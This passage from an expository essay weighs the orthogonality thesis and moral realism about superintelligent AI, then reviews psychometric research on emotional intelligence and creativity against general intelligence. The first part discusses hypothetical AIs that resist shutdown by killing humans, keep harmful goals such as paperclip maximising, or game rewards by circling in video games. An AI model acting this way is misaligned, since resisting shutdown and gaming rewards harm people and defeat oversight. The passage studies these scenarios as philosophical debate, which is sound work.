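This account plausibly explains how moral concern could grow in social animals that already care about someone, but it gives much less reason to expect concern from an agent that starts with none and never has to justify itself to equals.

Moral realists, who believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them, can offer a more direct argument:

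1. There are objective moral facts.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. Any agent that knows what it morally ought to do is motivated to do it.
4. A sufficiently intelligent agent would therefore be motivated to act morally.

*Against Coercion (2026)* argues that if moral truths are real in the same sense as mathematical ones, people and machines have a decent chance of agreeing about values. A machine that was a genuine moral agent would then follow the true morality whether or not its designers wanted it to.

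Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards a necessary link between moral judgement and motivation, and 45 per cent leaned the other way. The argument depends on both claims, so at most 41 per cent of these specialists could accept all of it. The true figure is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject the link with motivation.

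### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the opposing view the orthogonality thesis. It holds that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in principle have almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include an agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that wants as many paperclips as possible.

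Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, whatever they are. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The man would always choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning his week to get what he wants, which is all Bostrom's definition requires.

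The thesis has exceptions. Bostrom notes that a very simple mind might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) concedes that the thesis is false if "taken literally". He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent might need twenty years each time it checked what it wanted. He defends a narrower claim: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". None of these exceptions rules out a goal for being cruel or pointless.

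The thesis draws heavily on Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. For example, knowing that an antibiotic will cure an infection does not move a patient to take it unless she wants to get better. If moral beliefs work in the same way, an agent could know everything about right and wrong and still have no desire to do what is right.

Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. Moral beliefs might motivate an agent but lose to some stronger desire. A highly intelligent agent might never form such beliefs, or its mind might be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to human beliefs and desires. Bostrom also allows that some moral facts may motivate everyone who fully understands them, but an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them.

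Armstrong was answering people who expect any sufficiently intelligent being to behave morally. One of them, A. Kornai, had started from Gewirth's argument in thinking about the morality of machines. Armstrong mostly describes how someone could build the agent that these people think impossible. Suppose that engineers build an oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world, and connect it to a less intelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The second machine queries the oracle about the result of each possible action, then chooses the action that produces the most paperclips. The combined system has the oracle's foresight and the second machine's goal.

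A critic who thinks that such a system is impossible has to explain what would go wrong. The oracle might refuse to help, but then it would have goals of its own, and the critic would need to show that nobody could build an oracle without them. Armstrong does not claim to have proved that people could build a superintelligence with almost any goal. He finds it more plausible that some kinds of goals are impossible to build in than that every superintelligence would end up with one of a few goals. If some kinds of goals were impossible, the thesis would be false, but that would not show that the remaining goals are good.

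The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are common. Its name is misleading because "orthogonal" often means uncorrelated in statistics. Even if nearly every intelligent machine ever built were kind, and intelligence and kindness were strongly correlated, the thesis would still be true as long as a cruel one was possible. Bostrom also warns that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible without being easy to produce, so the thesis does not mean that designers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked.

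Writers on both sides sometimes forget that the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people who worry about AI of defending the claim about possibility and then drawing conclusions about how likely hostile machines are. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the thesis alone as evidence that a superintelligence would probably be dangerous. On the other side, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values (2026)* calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values, but an unrealistic scenario can still be possible. *SciFi-Benchmark (2025)* treats a language model's grasp of ethics and human intentions as a challenge to the thesis. But what a model understands may differ from what it would pursue, and one well-behaved system cannot show that a badly behaved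 one is impossible.

### Do moral judgements motivate by themselves?

The realist's argument fails if a person can sincerely judge that she ought to do something and feel no motivation to do it. Internalists think this is impossible, because motivation is part of what makes something a moral judgement. Externalists think motivation depends on something besides the judgement, usually a desire, such as the desire to do the right thing.

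Internalists point out that motivation closely follows judgement. If a woman protests outside abortion clinics and a friend persuades her that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting without needing a new desire first. Externalists reply that she may always have wanted to do what is right, which would explain the change equally well.

Followers of Hume add that beliefs and desires respond to the world in opposite ways. Someone who sees a clear sky should stop believing that it is raining, but can go on wanting rain through a long drought. They doubt that one state of mind could be both a belief and a desire. Their opponents answer that a good person's moral outlook might both represent an act as right and move her to do it.

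Much of the debate concerns the amoralist, someone who appears to make moral judgements competently but is indifferent to them. Internalists usually say such a person does not really mean the judgements, like an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the court he knows he did wrong.

The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that some patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, are real amoralists. They do well on tests of intelligence and reasoning and make normal moral judgements, but often fail to act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. One is that the patients lack moral concepts, and another is that they are motivated after all. Roskies wrote in 2007 that the evidence was inconclusive because nobody had yet done the best-designed tests.

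Dung argues that the realist would gain little even if internalism were true. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it does not imply that intelligent agents will make any. If a machine wrote excellent papers on ethics and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist could say that it had never genuinely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting". A realist could insist that great intelligence must bring genuine moral judgement and the motivation that comes with it, but this assumes what the argument was supposed to establish.

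### Does intelligence include choosing ends?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how people use the orthogonality thesis. In their reconstruction, the standard case that AI could destroy humanity has two premises. The first is that people may well build a superintelligent AI, which they could not control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

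They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine beyond human control would need general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human abilities, to a greater degree than people have. (This is different from Spearman's g.) The premise about goals is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the skill at reaching goals that Bostrom has in mind. But people can also ask whether a goal is worth having. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that enjoying the game matters more than winning, and let the child win.

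Müller and Cannon also imagine a superintelligent machine that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a machine to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To realise this, it must be able to think about the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. If its intelligence is too narrow for that thought, it seems too narrow to threaten humanity, but if it is broad enough, the machine might change its goal.

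Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligent machine could consider changing its goal, but it would need a standard for comparing the alternatives, and its current goal supplies that standard. If a machine devoted to making paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and will nearly always keep the goal it has.

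Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. It also offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the first machine does. The first machine agrees, but it does so for the sake of the paperclips.

Critics made a related point in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). One, a moral realist, accepted the orthogonality thesis because it concerns goals rather than beliefs about ethics. A machine could know that making paperclips was wrong and keep making them. Another imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent. They might never change sides, because their loyalties come from history rather than logic.

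These replies largely answer Müller and Cannon. An agent that can question its goals will not necessarily replace them or choose better ones. But Häggström's argument works best for an agent with one clear goal, whereas people have many vague, conflicting goals, and thinking about them often changes what people want. Häggström treats this as a symptom of human confusion, while Dung suggests that people may never revise their most basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen. Neither suggestion rules out machines with similarly vague, conflicting goals, which reflection could change in ways that are hard to predict.

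Häggström also concedes that most of his reasoning fails if the realist is right that moral facts exist, that we can know them and that they can motivate action. He doubts that all three claims hold, and notes that we might not survive even if they did. In an example he borrows from Bostrom, the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A machine that followed it might replace human beings with matter arranged to produce pleasure more efficiently.

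The philosopher Peter Railton, whose more cautious argument Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may have a common basis. If so, engineers might be unable to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without seriously damaging its other abilities. A highly intelligent but amoral machine would then be unlikely but still possible, so Railton's argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

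Dung points to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. Engineers can train such systems to become very good at earning almost any reward, including a pointless one. Systems that play video games, for example, have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this collected points. Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence needs. If only some rewards produced those abilities, intelligence would place some limits on goals.

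### What evidence from people could show

Both sides use scientists as examples. Armstrong contrasts humanitarians such as Darwin with the vindictive Newton, and lists a few scientists whose behaviour he considers evil, including Shirō Ishii, who led Japan's biological warfare programme in the Second World War. Dung cites computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Armstrong and Aaronson could both be right. A few brilliant people with bad values show that high intelligence, at least in humans, does not guarantee good values, but intelligence could still make good values more likely. Aaronson's observation suggests that it might, though great scientists differ from other people in education and social circles as well as intelligence.

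If more intelligent people tended to have better values, that would support the first view as it applies to people. But upbringing could explain such a correlation, so better evidence would come from following the same people over time to see whether their values improve as they learn to reason better. Neither result would refute the orthogonality thesis, and we could not infer much about machines from either unless we also knew the cause. If Singer is right, reasoning improves people's values by extending a concern for others that they already have, and a machine might lack that concern.

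A correlation near zero would count against the idea that understanding improves values, at least within the human range. A realist could reasonably object that this range is too narrow to show the connection, and Bostrom himself describes human minds as "a small and fairly tight cluster" among all possible minds. But a realist who makes this objection should be equally cautious about extending a positive human correlation to superintelligent machines.

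Evidence about moral reasoning alone would not settle the matter. If intelligent people justify their moral judgements better, they understand morality better, which defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept. The two views differ on what people want, so the most useful evidence is how people act when behaving well means giving something up.

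## How closely emotional intelligence follows general intelligence

Peter Salovey and John Mayer thought of emotional intelligence as a distinct ability to reason about emotions, much as people reason about words or shapes. If they were right, psychologists should be able to test it with questions that have right and wrong answers. The scores should correlate with other mental abilities, but not so closely that the tests only measure general intelligence.

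### The four branches

In 1997 Mayer and Salovey divided emotional intelligence into four branches, running from the simplest to the most complex:

1. Perceiving emotions in faces, voices, posture and other signals.
2. Using emotions to help with thinking, for example by saving a proofreading job for a subdued mood.
3. Understanding emotions, which includes knowing what causes them and how similar ones differ.
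4. Managing emotions, both one's own and other people's.

The simpler skills support the more complex ones. A manager who hears tension in an employee's voice may work out that he feels slighted rather than tired, which helps her decide what to say. Simonet, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?*, explain that many researchers now leave out the second branch because it overlaps too much with the others.

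For years most research relied on one test, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). In its perceiving tasks, people look at faces and artworks and rate how strongly each of several emotions is present. In the short form of the newer Geneva Emotion Recognition Test, people watch 42 video clips, each under four seconds long, in which an actor speaks a sentence in an invented language. They pick one of 14 emotions for each clip.

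In the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, people read about a situation and choose what the person in it most likely feels. Hendel and Brysbaert (2026) give an example in *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests*: "An irritating neighbour of Eve's moves to another state". The options are regret, hope, relief, sadness and joy, and the right answer is relief. In a companion test on managing emotions, people choose between four responses to a situation.

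### Who decides the right answer

Fiori and Vesely-Maillefer list the difficulty of scoring emotional answers as "correct" as a current challenge for ability tests. Eve, for example, might well feel joy if the neighbour was bad enough. Test designers have tried several solutions.

The MSCEIT scores answers by consensus. Schlegel, Witmer and Rammsayer (2017), in *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability*, explain that if 80 per cent of a reference group said an emotion was "not at all present" in a face, anyone who gives that answer scores .80. If another 10 per cent saw a slight trace of the emotion, anyone who agrees with them scores only .10, even if the person in the photograph really felt it. Consensus scoring therefore cannot distinguish an unusually perceptive answer from a mistaken one. Because most people agree with the majority on most items,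 scores also bunch near the top, and the test does little to separate good performers from excellent ones. Using experts as the reference group helps only if they recognise emotions better than other people do.

The Geneva recognition test counts an answer as right if it names the emotion the actor meant to express. This scoring doesn't depend on which answer most people choose, but acted emotions may look different from real ones. Tests of emotional understanding can use theories about which situations produce which emotions, such as the idea that relief follows the end of something unpleasant. The Geneva Emotional Competence Test, a longer test that covers several branches, uses research into which strategies work to score answers about managing emotions. That is probably a better standard than the most popular answer, although a remark that calms one colleague may anger another.

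The choice of scoring also affects how strongly emotional intelligence scores correlate with general intelligence. A test that cannot separate good performers from excellent ones misses some of the differences that might have correlated with general intelligence.

### The correlation for each branch

In *Emotional Intelligence: An Integrative Meta-Analysis and Cascading Model*, Joseph and Newman (2010) found an average correlation of .10 between perceiving emotions and cognitive ability across 21 studies. This was the lowest correlation among the four branches of emotional intelligence. Schlegel and her colleagues advise caution about this figure because all 21 studies used the MSCEIT, which tests perception with just four faces and some artworks.

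Researchers gave 214 young adults in Bern the Geneva emotion recognition test and a reasoning test made up of figures. Scores on the two tests had a correlation of .26 after allowing for gender, close to the average of .22 in an earlier meta-analysis of mostly old studies. People who could detect smaller differences in how long two flashes of light lasted also tended to be better at recognising emotions, with a correlation of .23. The researchers suggest that sharp senses help people notice small facial movements, while reasoning helps them use what they know about emotions to label what they see.

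In a larger meta-analysis published in 2019, Olderbak and colleagues found correlations with fluid and crystallised intelligence ranging from about .20 for perceiving and managing emotions to .43 for understanding them. If these figures are right, the more intelligent of two people also understands emotions better about 64 per cent of the time, but is better at perceiving or managing them only about 56 per cent of the time. Understanding is the branch that looks most like ordinary reasoning, because a person can work out Eve's feelings from a description in words, without seeing her face.

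Bryan and Mayer covered a broader range of abilities in their meta-analysis of 87 studies and 2,322 correlations. They classed emotional, social and personal intelligence (reasoning about personality) as "people-centred" and spatial, quantitative and fluid abilities as "thing-centred". They classed verbal abilities and long-term memory as mixed. They corrected all their average correlations for measurement error.

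| Abilities compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two thing-centred abilities | .74 |
| Two mixed abilities | .62 |
| Two people-centred abilities | .43 |
| A thing-centred and a mixed ability | .43 |
| A people-centred and a mixed ability | .36 |
| A people-centred and a thing-centred ability | .29 |

Every average correlation is positive, so the positive manifold extends to skill with people. But skill with people correlates less strongly with spatial and mathematical ability than those abilities do with each other. Most of the studies tested college students, whose narrow range of ability could have lowered the correlations. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since it should also have lowered the correlations between thing-centred abilities, which still averaged .74.

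The people-centred abilities are only loosely related to one another. Emotional intelligence correlated at only .23 with social intelligence, no more than with some of the thing-centred abilities. General tests of emotional intelligence correlated with one another at .52, and tests of emotion recognition at .57, but the two kinds of test correlated with each other at only .33. Someone who is good at naming the feeling in a face is therefore only somewhat more likely than average to do well on a general test of emotional intelligence.

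### Why questionnaires give a different answer

All these figures come from scored tests. Questionnaires on which people describe their own emotional tendencies produce very different results. *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence* (Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues, 2017) combined 142 data sources on 36,268 people. It compared scores on both tests and questionnaires with the general factor of personality, which is what the five main personality traits have in common. People who score high on this factor tend to describe themselves as sociable, agreeable, conscientious, open to experience and emotionally stable.

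This personality factor correlated at about .85 with self-reported emotional intelligence and at about .28 with emotional ability. The first correlation is so high that the researchers think the questionnaires and the factor may measure the same thing. Schlegel and her colleagues report a growing consensus that scores on these questionnaires are unrelated to conventional intelligence.

People are also poor judges of their own emotional skill. Hendel and Brysbaert cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Murphy and Lilienfeld, which covered 85 studies and 14,327 participants. It found a correlation of .10 between how well people think they read others and how well they do on tests. People estimate their own intelligence somewhat better, with a correlation of .29.

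### A broad ability under g

Correlations between pairs of tests cannot show where emotional intelligence belongs in the hierarchy of abilities, so in 2014 Carolyn MacCann and three colleagues gave 688 students the MSCEIT and a wide range of ordinary ability tests. They then compared several statistical models of how the scores were related. In the best model, perceiving, understanding and managing emotions formed a single ability, which sat under g beside broad abilities such as fluid and crystallised intelligence.

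The model that included general intelligence (g) fit slightly better than one in which the abilities correlated with no g above them. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, the two models scored .977 and .976.

*A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) repeated the analysis with 830 people and different tests, because the result might have depended on peculiarities of the MSCEIT. It measured perceiving with ten pictures of eyes, and understanding and managing with short situational tests. For comparison it used two ordinary tests, one of letter and number series and one of verbal reasoning. The emotional tests correlated with one another at about .50 on average and with the two ordinary tests at about .38.

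A model with one factor for all the tests fitted poorly, at .813 on the same index. Placing the three emotional branches directly under g, as separate abilities, raised the fit to .903, and grouping them into one emotional ability under g raised it to .939. This last improvement is good evidence that emotional tests share something beyond what g explains. The emotional ability loaded .70 on g, almost as high as fluid intelligence at .74.

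The loading is higher than the correlations of .20 to .43, but the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable. The loading is for what three branches have in common, after the model has removed measurement error, which was large here (the eyes test had a reliability of only .59). It is also a correlation with g, not with another ability. Multiplying the two loadings predicts a correlation of .52 between emotional and fluid intelligence, which is closer to the other results but still higher.

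The .70 figure deserves some scepticism for another reason. The model at first produced an impossible value for crystallised intelligence, and Evans and colleagues fixed this by constraining crystallised intelligence to be identical to g. In effect, .70 is the correlation between emotional ability and whatever their verbal reasoning test measured. The study also included only three broad abilities below g, too few to test whether a single factor explains their correlations. Here too, a model of correlated abilities without g fitted just as well. The replication is stronger evidence for grouping the emotional branches together than for any exact correlation between them and g.

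### Do the tests measure vocabulary?

The importance of a verbal test in that model points to the most serious objection to ability tests of emotional intelligence, which is that someone might see what a face expresses and still choose the wrong word for it. Hendel and Brysbaert report that in earlier research the test with Eve's neighbour correlated with vocabulary at .5. The Geneva recognition test correlated at about .4 with both vocabulary and reasoning, only slightly below its correlation of .5 with other emotional tests. Hendel and Brysbaert argue that a test of emotional skill should also be related to how well people get on with others, or else its name is misleading.

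To check, they recruited 227 native English speakers aged 30 to 60 online and gave them about an hour and a half of tests and questionnaires. Four tests measured how well people recognise or understand emotions: the Geneva test, the situational test of understanding, and two tests in which people see only an actor's eyes. A vocabulary test and a general knowledge quiz measured crystallised intelligence. The participants also rated their own empathy, social confidence, loneliness and satisfaction with life, and answered questions about their friends and family, their reading, and their interest in jobs that involve working with people.

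The four emotional tests correlated with one another, which suggests that they measure some common skill. But an algorithm that sorted all the measures into clusters grouped the emotional tests with vocabulary, general knowledge and a test of recognising authors' names. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 simulated datasets, using a shorter list of measures, the vocabulary test and all four emotional tests were in the same cluster at least 99 per cent of the time.

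The emotional tests had almost no positive correlations with the questionnaires. People who did better on the Geneva test rated themselves as less effective with other people (−.20) and less socially confident (−.30). One of the eyes tests was a partial exception, correlating at .30 with a discreet kind of curiosity, such as enjoying other people's conversations on a train, and at .17 with how competent people felt at work that involves people.

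Difficult words cannot be the whole explanation. One of the eyes tests uses only six emotions, all with common names such as anger and fear, yet it belonged to the cluster as strongly as the others did. Hendel and Brysbaert note the irony that this test might work well as a non-verbal part of an ordinary intelligence test.

Perhaps people who pick up many words and facts from experience also pick up more about how emotions look and what causes them. Emotional knowledge would then be partly crystallised intelligence. Völker favoured a similar explanation for her results with German students, whose scores for recognising, understanding and managing emotions were related mainly to general knowledge, verbal fluency and word meaning. If so, the overlap with vocabulary is real and doesn't invalidate the emotional tests, but it makes emotional intelligence less distinct than Salovey and Mayer had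 hoped.

Vocabulary can still distort particular findings. In a large international study, women outscored men by about 0.2 standard deviations on the best-known eyes test, which uses dozens of words for states of mind. Women also know those words better, by 0.35 standard deviations, so vocabulary may explain the difference in scores. In Hendel and Brysbaert's data, women did better on an updated version of that test, but men did slightly better on the test with six common words.

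Hendel and Brysbaert have stronger evidence that the tests overlap with crystallised intelligence than that they have little to do with social life. All their measures of social life were self-reports, and people judge their own emotional skill badly. They reply that this objection implies that people who say they are lonely may not be. That is a fair answer about loneliness, but less so about social skill, since someone who misreads other people may also fail to notice that they annoy them. The scored tests and the questionnaires fell into separate clusters, so the method of measurement could explain part of the pattern. The study also left out fluid intelligence and emotion management, and its final statistical model had a fit index of only .81, well below the usual minimum of .90.

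Observed behaviour would be a better check than self-reports. Hendel and Brysbaert describe a study by McLean and colleagues, who tested police officers with body-camera videos of encounters with citizens. Officers who recognised emotions better had fewer incidents involving force over 18 months. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for shift and precinct, and they had not measured the officers' intelligence.

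### Predicting outcomes beyond IQ

Defenders of emotional intelligence accept that it overlaps with other abilities. Mayer and his colleagues now put its correlations with spatial, mathematical and verbal intelligence at about .6 after correction for measurement error, and regard this as normal for a broad ability under g. They argue that emotional tests are worthwhile because they predict outcomes such as job performance, good relationships and psychological health better than intelligence tests alone.

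There is only weak evidence that ability tests of emotional intelligence help predict job performance in general once intelligence and personality are known. *The relation between emotional intelligence and job performance* (2010), a meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues, found corrected correlations of .24 to .30 between job performance and every type of emotional measure, including ability tests. But bright people tend to do well both at work and on emotional tests, so the researchers also measured what the tests add beyond intelligence and personality. According to Emotion Researcher's *Emotional Intelligence*, ability tests explain a further 0.4 per cent of the variance in job performance in that meta-analysis and 0.2 per cent in Joseph and Newman's.

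These shares correspond to correlations of only about .06 and .04. They do not support Goleman's claim that emotional intelligence can matter more than IQ.

Ability tests do better in jobs that require emotional labour, such as customer service, where employees have to stay calm and friendly with difficult people. In these jobs, the tests explain an additional 1.5 per cent of the variance in performance, equivalent to a correlation of about .12. Joseph and Newman identified the ability to regulate emotions as the main reason. In their model, perceiving emotions helps people understand them, understanding helps people regulate them, and regulation improves performance.

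Simonet and colleagues think that researchers should expect this pattern because emotional intelligence is for solving emotional problems. It should therefore predict how people cope with stress or maintain close relationships better than it predicts success in general. They gave students the Geneva Emotional Competence Test and a test of fluid intelligence. Recognising emotions and regulating one's own feelings both helped to predict grades and emotional engagement with college, even after the researchers accounted for fluid intelligence and the five main personality traits. However, the two skills predicted these outcomes in opposite directions, which makes it a problem to combine them into a single score.

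Regulation was also the only emotional skill that the test measured reliably enough to justify a separate score once general ability was accounted for. In Völker's study, it differed from the other abilities in that students who regulated their emotions better were slightly worse at verbal fluency.

Even a clear gain in prediction would not prove that emotional intelligence is a separate ability. Bryan and Mayer point out that adding a second test can improve a prediction simply by adding more reliable information. If one short vocabulary test predicts grades, a second will usually improve the prediction a little, even though both measure the same ability. Bryan and Mayer therefore relied on the pattern of correlations between abilities, in which emotional tests differ from mathematical and spatial ones.

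### Emotional intelligence and a good life

The broadest evidence on outcomes comes from Tyler Robinson and Ethan Zell's 2026 meta-analysis of 62 earlier meta-analyses, which covered more than 3,000 studies and over a million people. Emotional intelligence had an average correlation of .28 with flourishing, which includes mental and physical health, psychological adjustment and success at work. Petrova (2026) reports in *Massive review confirms the connection between emotional intelligence and human flourishing* that this link was at least as strong as the link between flourishing and any of the five main personality traits.

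Robinson and Zell's university explained the result in *Robinson Publishes Work on Emotional Intelligence* (2026) by saying that people who reason better about emotions are more fulfilled in many areas. This goes too far, because the .28 correlation combines ability tests with questionnaires that hardly measure reasoning. The link was weaker for ability tests and strongest when people rated both their own emotional intelligence and success. People with a generally high opinion of themselves will give high ratings on both, which can produce a correlation even if they have no special skill with emotions.

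The figure is also little help in judging whether emotional intelligence matters more than general intelligence, because it doesn't estimate what emotional intelligence adds once IQ is known. Partly because language models now match or beat people on written emotional tests, Robinson and Zell themselves raise the possibility that these tests measure reading comprehension.

Combining studies cannot remove a flaw that most of them share. In *A meta-synthesis of emotional intelligence research*, Davis and Mahoney (2026) assessed 73 reviews in this field for rigour and exaggerated language. They did so because people use such reviews to plan interventions, but nobody had critically examined the reviews' quality.

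A correlation of .28 also cannot show that emotional skill makes people flourish. People with secure jobs and happy marriages may find it easier to stay calm and pay attention to others, and a stable childhood could lead to both emotional skill and success. Experiments that train people's emotional skills and then follow their lives would test this more directly, but Robinson and Zell excluded training studies.

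## How closely creativity follows general intelligence

Psychologists call something creative when it is both new and useful. By that definition, an exact copy of an old bridge isn't creative, and a melody composed by rolling dice probably isn't either, because it is unlikely to be worth hearing. Most tests of creativity have no right answers, whereas tests of emotional intelligence have right answers that are hard to justify. Intelligence tests reward people for finding answers that the designer already knew, so someone could plausibly do very well on them and rarely have an original idea.

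### Scoring uses for a brick

Researchers usually measure creative potential in the laboratory by testing divergent thinking, the production of many varied and original answers to an open question. In the best-known task, people list uses for an everyday object such as a brick. One person might write "build a wall, build a shed, build a path, prop open a door, hold down papers", while another might write only "grind it up to make red paint" and "heat it by the fire to warm a bed".

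Researchers can score these lists in several ways. Fluency is the number of ideas, so the longer list scores five and the shorter one scores two. Flexibility is the number of different kinds of idea, and both lists score about two, since the longer one includes only building and weighing things down. The shorter list, with paint and bed-warming, probably scores higher on originality.

Older studies often measured originality by counting the answers that nobody else in the sample gave. This favours people who give many answers, because each extra answer is another chance to be unique. The score also depends on sample size, since an answer that is unique among 50 people may turn up many times among 5,000. A dull answer also counts as original if nobody else gave it.

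Many researchers now rely on judges instead. In *Intelligence and Creativity Share a Common Cognitive and Neural Basis*, Frith, Elbich and colleagues had four trained raters score each answer from 1 (not at all creative) to 5 (very creative) without knowing who had given it. They also told participants to come up with something clever, funny or original. That instruction matters because people asked for as many uses as possible have no reason to leave out the dull ones.

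Judges can rate finished work, such as a poem about an embarrassing moment, in the same way. Researchers usually measure creative achievement with inventories. The Creative Achievement Questionnaire covers ten fields, including dance, cookery and scientific discovery. Each field has eight statements, ranging from having no training or achievement to having won awards or published work. People fill in the inventory themselves, but they report what they have done, which is harder to misjudge than how perceptive they are. Its main weakness is that most people score close to zero in most fields.

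A person can do divergent thinking in two minutes, but creative achievement also takes years of work, training and an audience that values the result. Scores on the uses task predict real creative activity only moderately. A musician might have many original ideas for melodies but few for ways to use a brick.

### What the meta-analyses found

Three recent meta-analyses found average correlations between intelligence and creativity ranging from .16 to .27. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (2021) combined 849 correlations from 112 studies of 34,610 people and found an average of .25. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) found an average of .16 from 117 correlations in 30 studies. *Cognitive ability and creativity* (Serban, Kepes and colleagues, 2023) covered 135 samples of adults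 and a much wider range of creativity measures, and found an average of .27.

These figures are not directly comparable because only the .25 includes a correction for measurement error. The table puts them on the same footing.

| Measure of creativity | People | Average correlation as measured | After correction for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent thinking | 34,610 | about .19 | .25 |
| Creative achievement | 21,748 | .16 | .21 |
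| Many kinds combined | 65,829 | .27 | .33 |

The correction removes much of the apparent gap between divergent thinking and achievement. It also explains why a well-known 2005 meta-analysis by Kim found a correlation of only .17 between divergent thinking and intelligence. Newer studies have not found a stronger relationship than older ones.

How divergent thinking is scored makes a larger difference. When researchers counted ideas, the average correlation with intelligence was .20. It rose to between .31 and .37 under the most favourable conditions, such as when they told people to be creative and scored the originality of the answers. When they presented the task as a game, usually with no time limit, the correlation was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps the pressure of a test affects scores on both kinds of task, or people playing a game don't try as hard. *The Relationship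 between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* does not settle which explanation is right.

Intelligence is more closely related to creative achievement in some fields than in others. Karwowski and colleagues found correlations of .19 in science, .09 in the arts and .06 in everyday creativity such as cooking and sport. A correlation of .19 means that the more intelligent of two people has the greater scientific achievement about 56 per cent of the time. The link may be strongest in science because science depends more on reasoning and because students need good school results to enter it. All these figures may be too low, since the participants were 27 years old on average and many had not had time to achieve much.

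Serban and colleagues probably found a higher average partly because they studied only adults, and the correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking tends to be higher in older samples. Another likely cause is that they counted some problem-solving tests as measures of creativity. One of these asks people to find a word that links three others, which has a right answer and resembles an ordinary verbal test. They also counted a questionnaire about people's knowledge of other cultures as a measure of cognitive ability. It had the highest correlation with creativity of any ability measure, which the researchers attribute partly to people rating both their own knowledge and their own creativity. Their average of .33 is therefore a poor estimate of how much original thinking depends on g.

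### Why one study found .63

In 2020, Frith and colleagues found a correlation of .63 between general intelligence and divergent thinking in 186 young adults. With a correlation of that size, the more intelligent of two people has the more original ideas in about 72 per cent of pairs.

The participants took 13 short tests of four broad abilities. In a brain scanner, they had 12 seconds to think of one creative use for each of 23 objects. Outside the scanner, they had two minutes to list uses for a box and another two for a rope. The researchers then estimated the correlations between the underlying abilities that these tests and tasks measure.

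| Ability | Latent correlation with divergent thinking |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary (crystallised intelligence) | .54 |
| Turning and folding shapes in the imagination | .41 |
| Reasoning (fluid intelligence) | .39 |
| Retrieving words quickly, such as names of animals | .32 |
| **g** | **.63** |

The same model shows how a correlation of .63 can shrink to .25 in an ordinary study. Fluid intelligence loaded .79 on g, so its predicted correlation with divergent thinking is .63 × .79, or .50 (the actual figure was lower). The box task loaded .84 on divergent thinking, which reduces fluid intelligence's predicted correlation with that one task to .42. A typical study might use a single reasoning test, and if that test correlated .60 with fluid intelligence, its correlation with the box task would be about .25.

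The usual correction for reliability recovers only part of this loss, because it removes random error but not the effect of skills specific to one test, such as a knack for number series. Error can also hide most of a relationship. In 1965 Wallach and Kogan reported a correlation of only .09 in 151 children, and their study became a leading argument that creativity and intelligence are separate. Paul Silvia re-analysed their data in 2008 using latent variables and found a correlation of .22.

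Scoring explains some of the remaining gap, because Frith and colleagues asked for creative answers and had judges rate them. In the studies covered by the 2021 meta-analysis, researchers asked people for many ideas in 59 and for original or creative ones in only 14.

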